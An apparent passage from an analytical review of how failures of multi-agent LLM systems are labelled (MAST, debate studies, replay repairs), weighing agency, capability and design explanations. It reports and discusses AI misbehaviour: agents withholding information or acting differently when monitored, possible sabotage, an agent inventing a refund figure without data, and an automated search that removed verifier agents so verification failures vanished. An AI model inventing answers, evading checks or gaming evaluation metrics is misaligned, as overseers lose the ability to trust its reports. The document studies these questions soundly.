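The broad categories are so common that a program could score well without reading the debates. Recovery failures, where the group does not correct an error, appear in 95% of the 3,211 failed debates, and consensus failures in 83%. A program that assigned the five most common categories to every debate would produce 16,055 labels, of which 10,245 would match the study's own 10,701, for an F1 of 0.77. If the 200 debates had a similar mix, the baseline for judging the 0.91 score is about 0.77.

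The researchers also used a language model to label 500 successful debates, without giving it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tool or evidence use | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

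The researchers conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. The first two rows show that successful debates contain just as many reasoning errors as failed ones, so a reasoning error in a failed debate is poor evidence of why it failed. The larger differences are harder to interpret because a recovery failure means the group did not repair an error or keep the better-supported answer. By definition, this is less likely in a debate that ended with the right answer.

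The prompts also differed. The one for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the one for successful debates allowed the model to report no errors. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret only the large gaps, but another part of their study casts doubt on one of those, the gap in premature consensus. They had a model label 152 pairs of debates without knowing the outcomes. Both debates in a pair were on the same question, but one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

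The model and the exact definition had also changed, so this does not directly refute the gap between 20% and 71%. But pairing the questions and hiding every outcome makes the comparison fairer, and the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the prompts or from harder questions. This check is impossible in studies that apply MAST only to failed runs, such as *Ask Your Advisor*. The debate researchers recommend using their labels as evidence for debugging, not as single causal explanations.

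### Assigning responsibility

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, label failures by what was responsible for them. Their taxonomy covers both single agents that use tools and teams of agents. They applied it to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. They call a failure "agentic" if avoidable behaviour by an agent was mainly responsible, "non-agentic" if outside conditions were, and "mixed" if both contributed materially or the evidence did not favour either.

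Their example is a failed call to an outside tool. If the agent invented a wrong argument for the call, the failure is agentic. If the request was valid but the service was down, it is non-agentic. If the service returned a malformed reply and the agent did not check it, the failure may be mixed. Annotators also have to record the stage at which the defect entered the process, if the evidence shows it, rather than the stage at which someone noticed it.

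Li and colleagues report agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a model. Their second human annotator labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers without seeing earlier labels or model outputs. On responsibility, the two annotators had kappas of 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for papers. Across all the dimensions they labelled, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, up from about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. Four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) agreed less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398 on a dimension called grounding.

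Agreement (kappa) between a person and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on the type of failure was 0.72 for papers and 0.81 for GitHub. The GitHub figure is higher than the 0.65 between two people on the same dimension, but this may not mean that the model was the better annotator. Language models also suggested candidate labels during the annotation, and if the first annotator saw them, they could have raised agreement between the person and the model. The samples also differed, since the model labelled the full dataset.

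On GitHub, 51.7% of failures were agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and 0.8% mixed. The mixed share is small partly because the rules reserve that label for cases without a single dominant source. The responsibility labels are somewhat related to where failures were fixed. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found a visible fix for 17. People had fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent and four of the seven agentic ones inside it. But the annotators could use descriptions of fixes as evidence, so the repair may have determined the label in some cases.

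This scheme only partly separates agency problems from capability limits. It distinguishes a broken service from a badly behaved agent, but it would label a failure as agentic both when the agent cannot form a valid request and when it has a reason to send a bad one.

The share of each failure type also depends on where the failures were collected. Failures of outside tools and interfaces make up 26.3% of the GitHub records and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn that the two sources may just make different failures visible. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, whose creators built it from traces of agents doing benchmark tasks.

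### Agreeing on a symptom

Even careful annotators who agree may have identified a symptom rather than a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it, and they apply this argument to MAST's labels. They propose restoring a run to an intermediate state, changing only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and letting the agent continue.

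Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a related method on single coding agents. They restarted an agent many times from different points in its failed run and counted how often it went on to succeed. If a step caused the failure, the success rate should be lower just after it than just before. Four LLM judges had labelled the step they thought was the first mistake in each run, but the success rate did not fall at 66% of their labels.

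A human annotator and another model agreed with each other more than with any of the judges, giving the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. But the researchers found no fall at 5 of the 10 human labels they tested, or at 9 of the model's 12.

A step can cause a failure even if the measured success rate stays steady across it. Suppose an agent misreads a certain file nine times out of ten, succeeds 80% of the time when it reads the file correctly, and never succeeds when it misreads it. Its chance of success before opening the file is only 8%, so misreading the file lowers that chance by just 8 points, a drop that could easily go undetected in a few dozen restarts. The method is therefore better at finding occasional mistakes than constant capability limits.

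Annotators can also agree on where a failure occurred simply because the label usually falls on the last step. On two sets of customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always choosing the last step matches the reference label 88% and 96% of the time.

In multi-agent runs, the cause of a failure may lie outside the agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw text of 58 failed Magentic-One runs for which people had already named the agent responsible. In 26 of the runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the supervising agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these 26 runs, the human labellers had blamed an agent other than the supervisor. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but correcting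 it would not necessarily have kept the filter from ending the run.

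## What MAST's fourteen labels say about cause and motive

None of MAST's fourteen definitions requires the annotator to establish why an agent behaved as it did. The table below paraphrases them and gives each failure mode's share of all labels in the final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The last column lists findings that would point towards each explanation in a particular case. These findings are not part of MAST, and nearly all of them require rerunning the task, questioning the agent or inspecting the software.

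| Failure mode | What the agent or system does | Share | Evidence that would point to each explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | Breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% | Agency: obeys when obeying costs it nothing. Capability: a stronger model obeys the same prompt. Design: obeys once the requirement reaches it in clear words. |
| Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% | Agency: oversteps only where it gains by doing so. Capability: confuses roles that a short prompt defines clearly. Design: stops when someone separates overlapping roles. |
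| Step repetition | Needlessly repeats a finished step | 15.7% | Agency: repeats more when pay rises with tokens used. Capability: repeats although the earlier result is in its context. Design: stops when the builders drop a fixed order of turns. |
| Loss of conversation history | Reverts to an earlier state and disregards recent messages | 2.8% | Agency: recalls the messages when it gains from them. Capability: cannot find text that is still in its context. Design: logs show that the software cut the text. |
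| Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Agency: runs longer when paid by the turn. Capability: cannot say whether a stated condition holds. Design: nobody stated a condition. |
| Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without good reason | 2.2% | Agency: restarts after findings that count against it. Capability: restarts after long or confusing messages. Design: the software sends the opening prompt again. |
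| Fail to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% | Agency: asks when questions are free. Capability: cannot name what is missing. Design: has no turn or route for questions. |
| Task derailment | Drifts away from the objective | 7.4% | Agency: the drift keeps serving one other goal. Capability: the drift follows errors and has no steady direction. Design: the brief points the wrong way. |
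| Information withholding | Does not share important information that it has | 0.85% | Agency: shares once sharing costs it nothing. Capability: cannot report the fact, or tell who needs it. Design: shares once the reply format has a place for it. |
| Ignored other agent's input | Disregards another agent's information or advice | 1.9% | Agency: ignores only advice that would cost it something. Capability: cannot apply the advice when told to. Design: the advice arrives late or not at all. |
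| Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Agency: the mismatch serves another goal and shrinks under monitoring. Capability: it is as common when nothing is at stake. Design: the software alters the intended action. |
| Premature termination | Ends the work before meeting its objectives | 6.2% | Agency: stops early when nobody can see the remaining work. Capability: cannot tell that work remains. Design: a turn limit ends the run. |
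| No or incomplete verification | Leaves out some or all of the checking | 8.2% | Agency: checks more when someone may inspect. Capability: cannot carry out the check. Design: no role includes it. |
| Incorrect verification | Checks, but inadequately | 9.1% | Agency: finds the faults when finding them pays. Capability: misses them even then. Design: the checklist leaves out the relevant test. |

The shares are approximate, partly because a language model assigned the labels. The counts also differ between two figures in an April 2025 version of the paper, with task verification making up 31.4% of labels in one and 21.3% in the other. In the final version, it makes up 23.5%.

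### Names that suggest a motive

People mostly use the words "disobey", "withholding" and "ignored" for deliberate acts. The four MAST modes with these words in their names make up about 16% of labels. Two other modes, which make up about 19%, have definitions that suggest incapacity. The definition of failing to ask for clarification begins with "inability", and the definition of missing a stopping point refers to a lack of recognition or understanding. Annotators rarely see motive or ability in a trace, so these percentages don't measure how many failures came from disloyalty or incompetence.

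MAST's "information withholding" label applies when an agent does not share important information that could affect other agents' decisions, whatever the reason for its silence.

Even the first condition is ambiguous. A language model can "have" a fact in the sense that the text is in its context, or in the stronger sense that it can use the text when it matters. An annotator can confirm from the trace that the text was in the context, but the model concealed the fact only if it had it in the stronger sense.

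### The phone agent

The paper illustrates information withholding with a run from AppWorld, in which a supervising agent carries out errands through agents that each specialise in one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The supervisor wants some contact information and tells the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway and doesn't tell the supervisor about the requirement. The supervisor doesn't ask what the login requires, and gives up on the task after several failed attempts.

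One possible explanation is a capability limit. The model may have read the sentence about phone numbers without connecting it to the address it had just received, or made the connection without working out that the supervisor, which had not read the documentation, needed the information. The Berkeley team favours something like the second explanation for coordination failures in general. It describes a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to model what others know, and proposes training models to infer what information other agents need. If the team is right, some of the failures classified in MAST as inter-agent misalignment come from a lack of skill in the individual model.

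The design of the system may also be at fault. AppWorld's prompts tell the service agents to ask the supervisor for clarification. But the phone agent had come across an error in its instructions and may not have needed clarification, and a rule about asking questions doesn't obviously cover reporting errors. A builder could add a line telling agents to report any requirement that conflicts with their brief. If the failure then went away, that would support the design explanation, although the new line would also make the task easier for a weak model.

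This would be an agency problem only if the phone agent had a goal that staying silent helped it achieve. The run gave it no payoff of its own. The nearest equivalent to Holmstrom's dislike of effort would be a habit, left over from training, of completing the current instruction instead of reopening it. That is possible, but self-interest doesn't fit the behaviour well. An agent that kept the username rule to itself for its own advantage would have no obvious reason to break the rule too, since the failed login only made more work. Deliberate sabotage would explain both the silence and the wrong username, but so would simple inattention, which requires no hidden goal. The agency explanation is therefore the least likely of the three here. That conclusion rests on the details of the episode, since the label would have been the same if the agent had been a saboteur.

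The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. A researcher could restore the run to the point just after the phone agent read the documentation and ask it which username the login needs. If it answered "an email address", it had misread the page. If it answered "a phone number", it could retrieve the fact when asked, but the question might have drawn its attention to a sentence it had overlooked. The researcher could then restart twice from the same point, once with a supervisor that invites corrections and once with a stronger model. If both changes worked, there might be no single cause.

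An annotator could also give the same few messages other labels, which would change how the episode looks. If the phone agent wrote down the phone-number rule before using the email address, the annotator could mark a reasoning-action mismatch, which sounds like confusion, whereas "withholding" sounds like secrecy. The supervisor's silence could count as a failure to ask for clarification.

### Where the categories overlap

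MAST's three categories come closer to naming causes than its modes do, but their boundaries are less clear. Reasoning-action mismatch is the largest mode under inter-agent misalignment, accounting for 13.2 of the category's roughly 32 percentage points, yet an agent working alone can also write a sensible plan and then do something else. Task derailment, at 7.4 points, doesn't require a second agent either. Only two modes in the category, withholding information and ignoring input, always involve another agent, and together they account for 2.75 points. Failure to ask for clarification adds 6.8 points if the agent should have asked another agent rather than the user.

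Later work by some of MAST's creators confirms that these modes also occur when an agent works alone. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the taxonomy to 310 runs of an agent that uses software tools to diagnose faults in online services. They found a reasoning-action mismatch in 92% of the failed runs with Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Typically, the agent identified the right next step and then issued a redundant or irrelevant command. They describe inter-agent misalignment as covering how agents communicate with each other "or the environment", which includes such cases but leaves "inter-agent" with little meaning.

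In the first version of the MAST paper, the Berkeley team tried to avoid this problem by leaving out failures that also occur when people use a single model. The criterion is sensible, but the final list doesn't meet it. Step repetition is the most common mode, and a single model can easily run the same search twice. The team connects repetition with rigid turn-taking, in which the software keeps calling on agents even when they have nothing left to do. That would be a design fault, but the label also covers an agent that was free to move on and didn't.

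The team's discussion of disobedience shows the difficulty most clearly. It gives three possible causes for an agent's failure to follow a specification: poor design of roles and workflow, an unclear prompt from the user, and limits of the underlying model. Only the first is squarely a matter of system design, the category in which the mode appears. (None of the three is an agent with aims of its own.)

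To separate these causes, the team asked ChatDev, the simulated software company, for a version of Wordle with a new word each day. ChatDev wrote a program that used a small fixed list of words. The team asked again, this time specifying that the game should have no fixed list. ChatDev produced another fixed list, along with new errors. The team took this as evidence that the fault lay in ChatDev's internal design rather than in the user's request.

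The second request makes an unclear prompt a less likely cause, at least for that program. But the result doesn't distinguish between capability and design as the cause, because both attempts used the same model and the same design. A stronger model in the same roles might have followed the clearer request, and so might the same model in different roles or working alone.

### The same labels in successful runs

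The MAST paper defines a failure as a case where the system does not achieve its task's objectives. By that definition, successful runs shouldn't contain failures, but the judge finds failure modes in them too. The team therefore compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT to see which modes are "fatal".

The comparison uses very few runs. The paper gives percentages instead of counts, but they imply 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT. If each system attempted 30 tasks, these counts match the success rates of 33.3% and 40% that the paper gives elsewhere.

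| Failure mode | ChatDev, 20 failed runs | MetaGPT, 18 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 2 | 2 |
| Information withholding | 1 | 1 |

The paper treats these modes as fatal because the judge marked them only in failed runs. For withholding, the evidence is one run each of ChatDev and MetaGPT. If the label were unrelated to the outcome, the ChatDev run would still be a failure with probability 20/30 and the MetaGPT run with probability 18/30, so both would be failures 40% of the time. For the four cases of missed stopping points, the chance that all would be in failed runs is about 15%. Withholding may well be harmful, but this comparison gives little reason to believe it.

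In MetaGPT, the judge marked disobedience of the task specification more often in successful runs (4 of 12, or 33%) than in failed ones (3 of 18, or 17%). This doesn't show that disobedience helps, because if seven of the 30 runs were labelled at random, at least four of them would be successes about 27% of the time. But the four cases still need explaining, since an agent that broke a requirement should not have satisfied the task. Perhaps the test of success didn't cover the requirement, or the judge was wrong.

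Sebin and colleagues compared more runs: 100 with Google's Gemini-3-Flash, 105 with Kimi-K2 and 105 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They found step repetition in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Repetition makes sense in their setting, where an engineer may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and the researchers suggest that it sometimes failed because it didn't check again. MAST's definition covers only unnecessary repetition, so the judge either ignored that word or misjudged which repetitions were necessary.

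They sort modes into fatal and non-fatal inconsistently. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models and name reasoning-action mismatch among the other fatal modes, but later list both as flaws from which a system can recover. Both descriptions could be true. A mode that appeared in half of all successes and nine-tenths of all failures would predict failure fairly well, and systems would still often recover from it. But then the division into two groups would be misleading.

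Premature termination is also on their fatal list, largely because of how it is defined. It means that the agent stopped before meeting its objectives, which almost describes a failed run. Recovery failures in the study of agent debates had the same problem. Other labels could be associated with failure because hard tasks produce more labels and more failures.

### Uses that do not depend on the cause

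An engineer can often manage without knowing the cause of a failure. A fact may go missing because one agent never sent it, because another received it and ignored it, or because the software deleted it from the conversation. The user sees the same wrong answer each time, which the Berkeley team argues is a good reason for fine-grained labels. MAST has a separate mode for each case, and an engineer who knows where the fact was lost knows which messages or software to examine first.

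Some remedies also work whatever the cause. When Sebin and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash often declared a fault fixed without adequate proof, they recommended that the software require hard evidence, such as a cleared alert, before letting the agent finish. This would stop both an agent that can't tell whether the fault has gone and one that prefers not to check. They recommended loop detectors for repeated tool calls for similar reasons. A label that describes only behaviour is enough for choosing such remedies, provided that the judge applies it accurately.

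The cause of a failure matters more for other decisions. A company deciding whether to wait for a better model, or whether to let another firm's agents into its system, needs to know what kind of failure it has. A count of missing verifications helps little with either decision.

### Resemblance to human organisations

More broadly, the Berkeley team compares multi-agent systems with organisations. It cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in his 1984 book on industrial accidents that when the parts of a system interact in complex ways and depend closely on each other, small faults can combine into disasters that nobody foresaw, even when the staff are competent. The team also cites research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents.

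The team matches some of MAST's modes to breaches of principles from research on high-reliability organisations, whose characteristics Karlene Roberts and Denise Rousseau set out in 1989. An agent that takes over another's role violates "extreme hierarchical differentiation", the sharp separation of ranks and duties. An agent that doesn't ask for clarification undermines "deference to expertise", the practice of letting whoever knows most about a problem guide the decision. The team concludes that many of the failures come from organisational design and coordination, and expects that better models alone will not remove them all.

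The comparison is useful because it suggests fixes. People who run dangerous operations have had to work out who may overrule whom, who repeats an instruction back and who checks the result. Builders of agent systems can borrow these rules without settling whether agents resemble employees in any deeper way.

It is weaker as a diagnosis. Perrow showed that a bad structure can defeat capable people, but that doesn't mean structure was to blame in a system whose members may not have been capable. Many of MAST's traces come from models such as GPT-4o, which made plenty of mistakes on their own. An inexperienced crew on a well-organised ship would also skip checks and misunderstand orders. Showing that structure caused a failure takes an experiment that changes the structure and keeps the model the same, not just a match between the failure mode and a principle of good management.

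The resemblance is even weaker evidence of self-interest, and the Berkeley team doesn't claim otherwise. Research on reliability is largely about how organisations fail when their members are trying to succeed. In Radner's and Groves's terms, these organisations are teams. Anyone arguing that agents behave like self-serving employees would have to draw on a different part of organisational research.

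*Intentional information withholding in cooperative groups* (Smith and Coll, 2026) discusses members of organisations who keep back valuable information although they know it would help their group succeed. So the withholding that MAST labels can be deliberate, at least among people, even in a group that is supposed to cooperate. But people also fail to share information because they forget to mention it or assume that everyone already knows it.

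An employee has a salary, a reputation and a life outside the firm, any of which can give them a reason to keep quiet. Economists use pay to explain why employees' interests diverge from their employer's. ChatDev's chief executive is an agent that was given its job title by a prompt. The prompts also tell the agents that they "share a common interest" in completing the customer's task. That doesn't guarantee loyalty, and training could have given the model tendencies that work against it. But the system gives the chief executive no separate reward and nothing to lose by telling the programmer what it knows. In Malenfant's game, by contrast, agents had private payoffs, which the researcher could vary to see whether behaviour changed.

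## What the ChatDev and MathChat repairs achieved

The Berkeley team also tried to fix some of the failures it had catalogued. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes two repairs to ChatDev and two to MathChat, a pair of AG2 agents that solve mathematics problems together. The team kept the same model in each comparison and changed the prompts, roles or message routes, so these trials come closer to testing what causes failures than labelling them does.

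In ChatDev, the team saw the chief product officer end discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the user's requirements. For the first repair, the team rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior in a conversation could end it, changed the instructions of the agent that tests the program, and dropped the line "We share a common interest" from the prompts. A gain could therefore come from any of these changes.

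ChatDev normally takes a program through a fixed series of stages and then stops. The second repair let work loop back until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The first MathChat repair gave the agents a more clearly structured prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the original pair with three agents. One reasoned through the problem without tools, another wrote and ran code, and a verifier reviewed their work. Only the verifier could end the discussion.

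| Success rate | Original | Rewritten prompts | New roles or routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| MathChat with GPT-4, 200 problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| MathChat with GPT-4o, 200 problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The 32 tasks come from an early version of ProgramDev and involve writing small programs, such as a chess game. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 short Python exercises. The original ChatDev already solved about 147 of them. One repair added about one more, and the other added about three.

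### Five more tasks out of 32

As counts, ChatDev's results on the programming tasks are 8, 11 and 13 out of 32. The larger gain, 15.6 percentage points, is five tasks. If the two versions had attempted separate samples of 32 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.250 × 0.750 / 32 + 0.406 × 0.594 / 32) ≈ 0.116,

or 11.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −7 to +38 points. The result fits a repair that did slight harm as well as one that more than doubled the success rate. For the rewritten prompts, the interval runs from about −13 to +32 points.

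Both versions attempted the same 32 tasks, so their results could be compared in pairs. A paired comparison would use only the tasks on which one version succeeded and the other failed. If the repair had no effect, each of these tasks would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse.

The team published only totals, 8 tasks solved by the original version and 13 by the looping version, and these fit different results. The looping version may have solved the original eight tasks and five new ones. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that the repair helped, and the five tasks would show where. Or it may have solved ten new tasks but lost five of the original eight. Fifteen tosses split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so this would look more like a system whose successes vary from run to run. Even the more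 favourable result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so one run of each version on 32 tasks could hardly have settled whether the repair helped.

To measure how much success rates vary between identical runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran single coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of twelve configurations. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and success rates varied even with it set to zero.

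The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to about 6 points over 32. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, or nearly three tasks. By this rough measure, ChatDev's rewritten prompts gained about as much as a rerun might by chance, and the looping version gained not quite twice as much. ChatDev's scores may vary more or less than those of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

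### Six runs of MathChat

The MathChat results are more reliable because the team ran every version six times. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt raised the average from 169.5 to 179.5 correct answers out of 200. With GPT-4o, each repair raised the average by nine or ten answers.

The team compared pairs of runs using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which calculates how often chance would produce differences so consistently in one direction. With GPT-4o, the p-value was 0.03 for each repair. That is the lowest two-sided value possible with six pairs (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 0.031), so the repaired version must have scored higher in all six. With GPT-4, the p-value for the new roles was 0.4, which is no evidence of a gain. Repeating the runs shows that a gain would probably recur on these 200 problems, but the result might differ on other problems.

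Part of the gain may have had little to do with coordination. The problems come from GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school mathematics problems, some of which lack a fact needed to solve them. Both repairs added a format for answering that a problem is unsolvable. If the original agents noticed the missing fact but answered in a form that the scoring program rejected, the new format could have added several correct answers without improving how the agents reasoned or worked together. This is less likely to be the main explanation because the new roles with GPT-4 included the same format and gained only 0.75 points. The format could still be the main explanation if the reorganisation lost about as many correct answers as the format added.

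Fewer failure labels do not always mean more successes. In both ChatDev and MathChat, the versions with new roles or routes received fewer failure labels than those with rewritten prompts. With GPT-4, however, MathChat solved more problems with the rewritten prompt.

### Why the gains might have been small

The Berkeley team concluded from these trials that the design of the system must cause some of the failures, because success rose while the model stayed the same. They also concluded that simple changes to prompts and roles are not enough and that the remaining failures call for more thorough redesign, because success did not rise very far.

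The MathChat results support the first conclusion, at least if design includes the answer format, and the ChatDev results point the same way without establishing it. The second conclusion is much less secure. (Whether the gains were small is itself partly a matter of presentation. Five percentage points may not sound like much, but the rewritten prompt removed about a third of MathChat's errors with GPT-4.)

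A weak model would also limit what these repairs could do. ChatDev's chief technology officer agent can send a program back only if it detects a fault. The same model wrote the program, and if it can't detect that a chess game allows illegal moves, another round of review won't help. But the reviewer might be capable and have a brief that had already lost one of the user's requirements. It would then approve a program that met the wrong brief, no matter how many rounds of review took place. Either problem would leave ChatDev with a disappointing score after the repair.

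Or the team may just have chosen poor repairs. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (December 2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues used a program to search for better ones. The program started with a coder, a tester and a reviewer modelled on MetaGPT, edited their code over 46 rounds, and scored each version by how few MAST labels its traces received. The original version received 38 labels on six tasks, or about 6.3 per task, and the best version received about one per task. Among other changes, the best version told the coder not to plan, review or explain, and added a verifier.

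These results suggest that the search found changes the team had missed, but they come from few tasks and are based on counts of labels rather than of working programs. The new verifier checks that the code and its tests are well formed and that the tests mention one of the program's functions. It doesn't run the code or the tests, so a program could pass and still do the wrong thing.

When Cemri and colleagues let the search change the number of agents, it removed the tester and the reviewer, leaving two coders. With no agents left to verify the work, the verification failures disappeared. This version scored about as well as the best legitimate design, but it wrote worse code.

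A follow-up by Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, did measure correct answers. It compared two searches for a better team of mathematics agents. Both received feedback on which answers were right, and one also received MAST labels. On 100 olympiad problems that neither search had used, the team found with MAST labels scored 33% and the other scored 25%, though elsewhere the post gives the difference as six points. The search with MAST labels had turned a chain of three agents into one of seven, including one that solves each problem again from scratch. An unpaired 95% interval for the eight-point difference runs from about −5 to +21 points, so this is only a hint that better-chosen repairs might achieve more.

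#### What a fixed model leaves open

Keeping the model fixed is the right way to test whether a change of design helps, but it can't show how much a change of model would help. A much stronger model in ChatDev's original roles might solve 28 of the 32 tasks, or only nine, and the Berkeley team's comparison would still have produced 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks. Learning whether failures persist in stronger models requires running the original and repaired designs with both a weaker and a stronger model.

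In MathChat's original design, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same (84.75% and 84.25%). With the new roles, GPT-4o scored 88.83%, compared with 85.50% for GPT-4. The benefit of the new roles may therefore have depended on the model. Because GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 in the original design, this comparison does not test what a clearly stronger model would do.

We can learn even less about agency problems from the repairs. Neither ChatDev repair gave an agent a payoff, changed what it could gain or included a check for signs that it was serving another goal. The looping version added supervision by requiring the chief technology officer to approve the work, but that would catch honest mistakes too. The reviewer was also the same model, so if an agent had a goal of its own, the reviewer might have shared it. A disappointing result therefore can't count as evidence of self-interest.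 To test for self-interest, the team would have had to vary what agents stood to gain, as Malenfant did.

The role rewrite removed the agents' declaration of common interest, and ChatDev then solved three more tasks. If that sentence had been making selfish agents cooperate, removing it should have lowered performance. But the rewrite also changed several other things, and the gain could have been due to chance, so this result hardly settles anything either.

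### Replaying a failed run

When a repaired system succeeds where the old one failed, the success may be due to chance. *Repair or Resample?*, from August 2026, describes a method for distinguishing the effect of a repair from the effect of running the task again. The researchers gave 200 web tasks to AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. The tasks included finding facts online and changing records on a website. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

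The researchers' software, SymTrace, records every reply that a model or tool gives during a run. To test a repair, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded replies up to a chosen step, stopping if any request differs from the one in the record. At the chosen step it adds an instruction to the agent's request, and from then on the model and tools respond live.

If a run of twelve steps went wrong at the seventh, the repaired run has the same first six steps, so a better ending can't be due to a lucky start. Chance can still affect the run from the seventh step onwards, so the researchers also restarted runs with only generic advice.

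Before attempting any repair, they checked how often the original failure recurred without one. It recurred in 68.0% of full reruns and in 80.8% of replays that resumed at the step where it had occurred. Nearly a third of full reruns would therefore have given a repair no failure to fix. Replay would probably have reproduced more failures if they had occurred later in the run. In the 71% of cases where only two or three steps could be held fixed, the recurrence rate was about 10 points higher with replay than with a full rerun. With nine or more fixed steps, it was about 26 points higher. Outside services also varied between runs. For example, Wikipedia's server answered a request in one original run but refused it in the replay.

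The researchers then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without advice | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Full rerun, asking the agents to reflect on their old answer | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Replay with generic advice at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Replay with generic advice at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
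| Replay with specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

Neither kind of feedback did better than retrying without feedback. But the agents saw only the final answer from the failed run, and the critic was a fixed instruction to verify assumptions and check the evidence, not another agent that had read the trace. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what detailed criticism could achieve.

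Some of the 37 successful reruns hadn't fixed anything. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they retrieved did not contain the observations. With the two feedback methods, the agents said they could not determine the rate, and the evaluator failed them. In the plain rerun they answered 30%, admitting that they were relying on general historical patterns. That was the expected answer, so the run counted as repaired.

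Successful runs also often failed when repeated. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changes, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. At that rate, one rerun of each would have lost about 28 successes. Researchers who rerun only the failures will miss such losses when they count the gains. The ChatDev trials avoided this bias because both versions attempted all 32 tasks, although their totals can still differ by chance.

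### What the targeted repair did

In the most successful method, software checked each step for visible symptoms, such as an agent requesting the same page again or answering without the tool results the task required. A language model then confirmed or rejected each suspicion. Neither had access to the correct answer. When their combined score passed a threshold, SymTrace replayed the run up to the suspicious step, gave the agent the evidence and told it to reconsider.

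The targeted method repaired five times as many failures as generic advice given at a random step, so continuing from the middle of a run doesn't explain the result. The method chose a better place to intervene and gave better advice, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

The published AG2 results are paired, so repairs can be compared failure by failure. Of the 171 failures, the targeted method repaired 28 and plain rerunning repaired 14. The two methods had only four repairs in common, so rerunning fixed ten failures that the targeted method did not. An exact test on the 34 failures that only one method repaired gives p = 0.024. ChatDev's published results don't allow this comparison.

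Most of the 108 repaired failures probably did not reflect a fixed limit on what the model could do, since the same model completed the task once it had a pointer to what had gone wrong. But a pointer makes the task easier, and a stronger model might not have needed one. The 428 unrepaired failures do not show that the model was incapable, because the advice could have been wrong or come too late.

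In some cases no advice could have helped. One task asked how much refund a customer should expect for orders cancelled in February 2023. The experiment had been set up with a placeholder instead of the shop's web address, so the agent's first request failed. The agent added "https" to the placeholder, failed again, and answered 58.99 without seeing any orders. The correct figure was 406.53, but no model could have found the orders without the address. The agent did make up the amount, but the evaluator would still have recorded a failure if a repair had led the agent to report the missing address instead. If many of the 462 failures on tasks from WebArena, the larger of the two benchmarks, began in this way, the repair rates understate what the methods can do.

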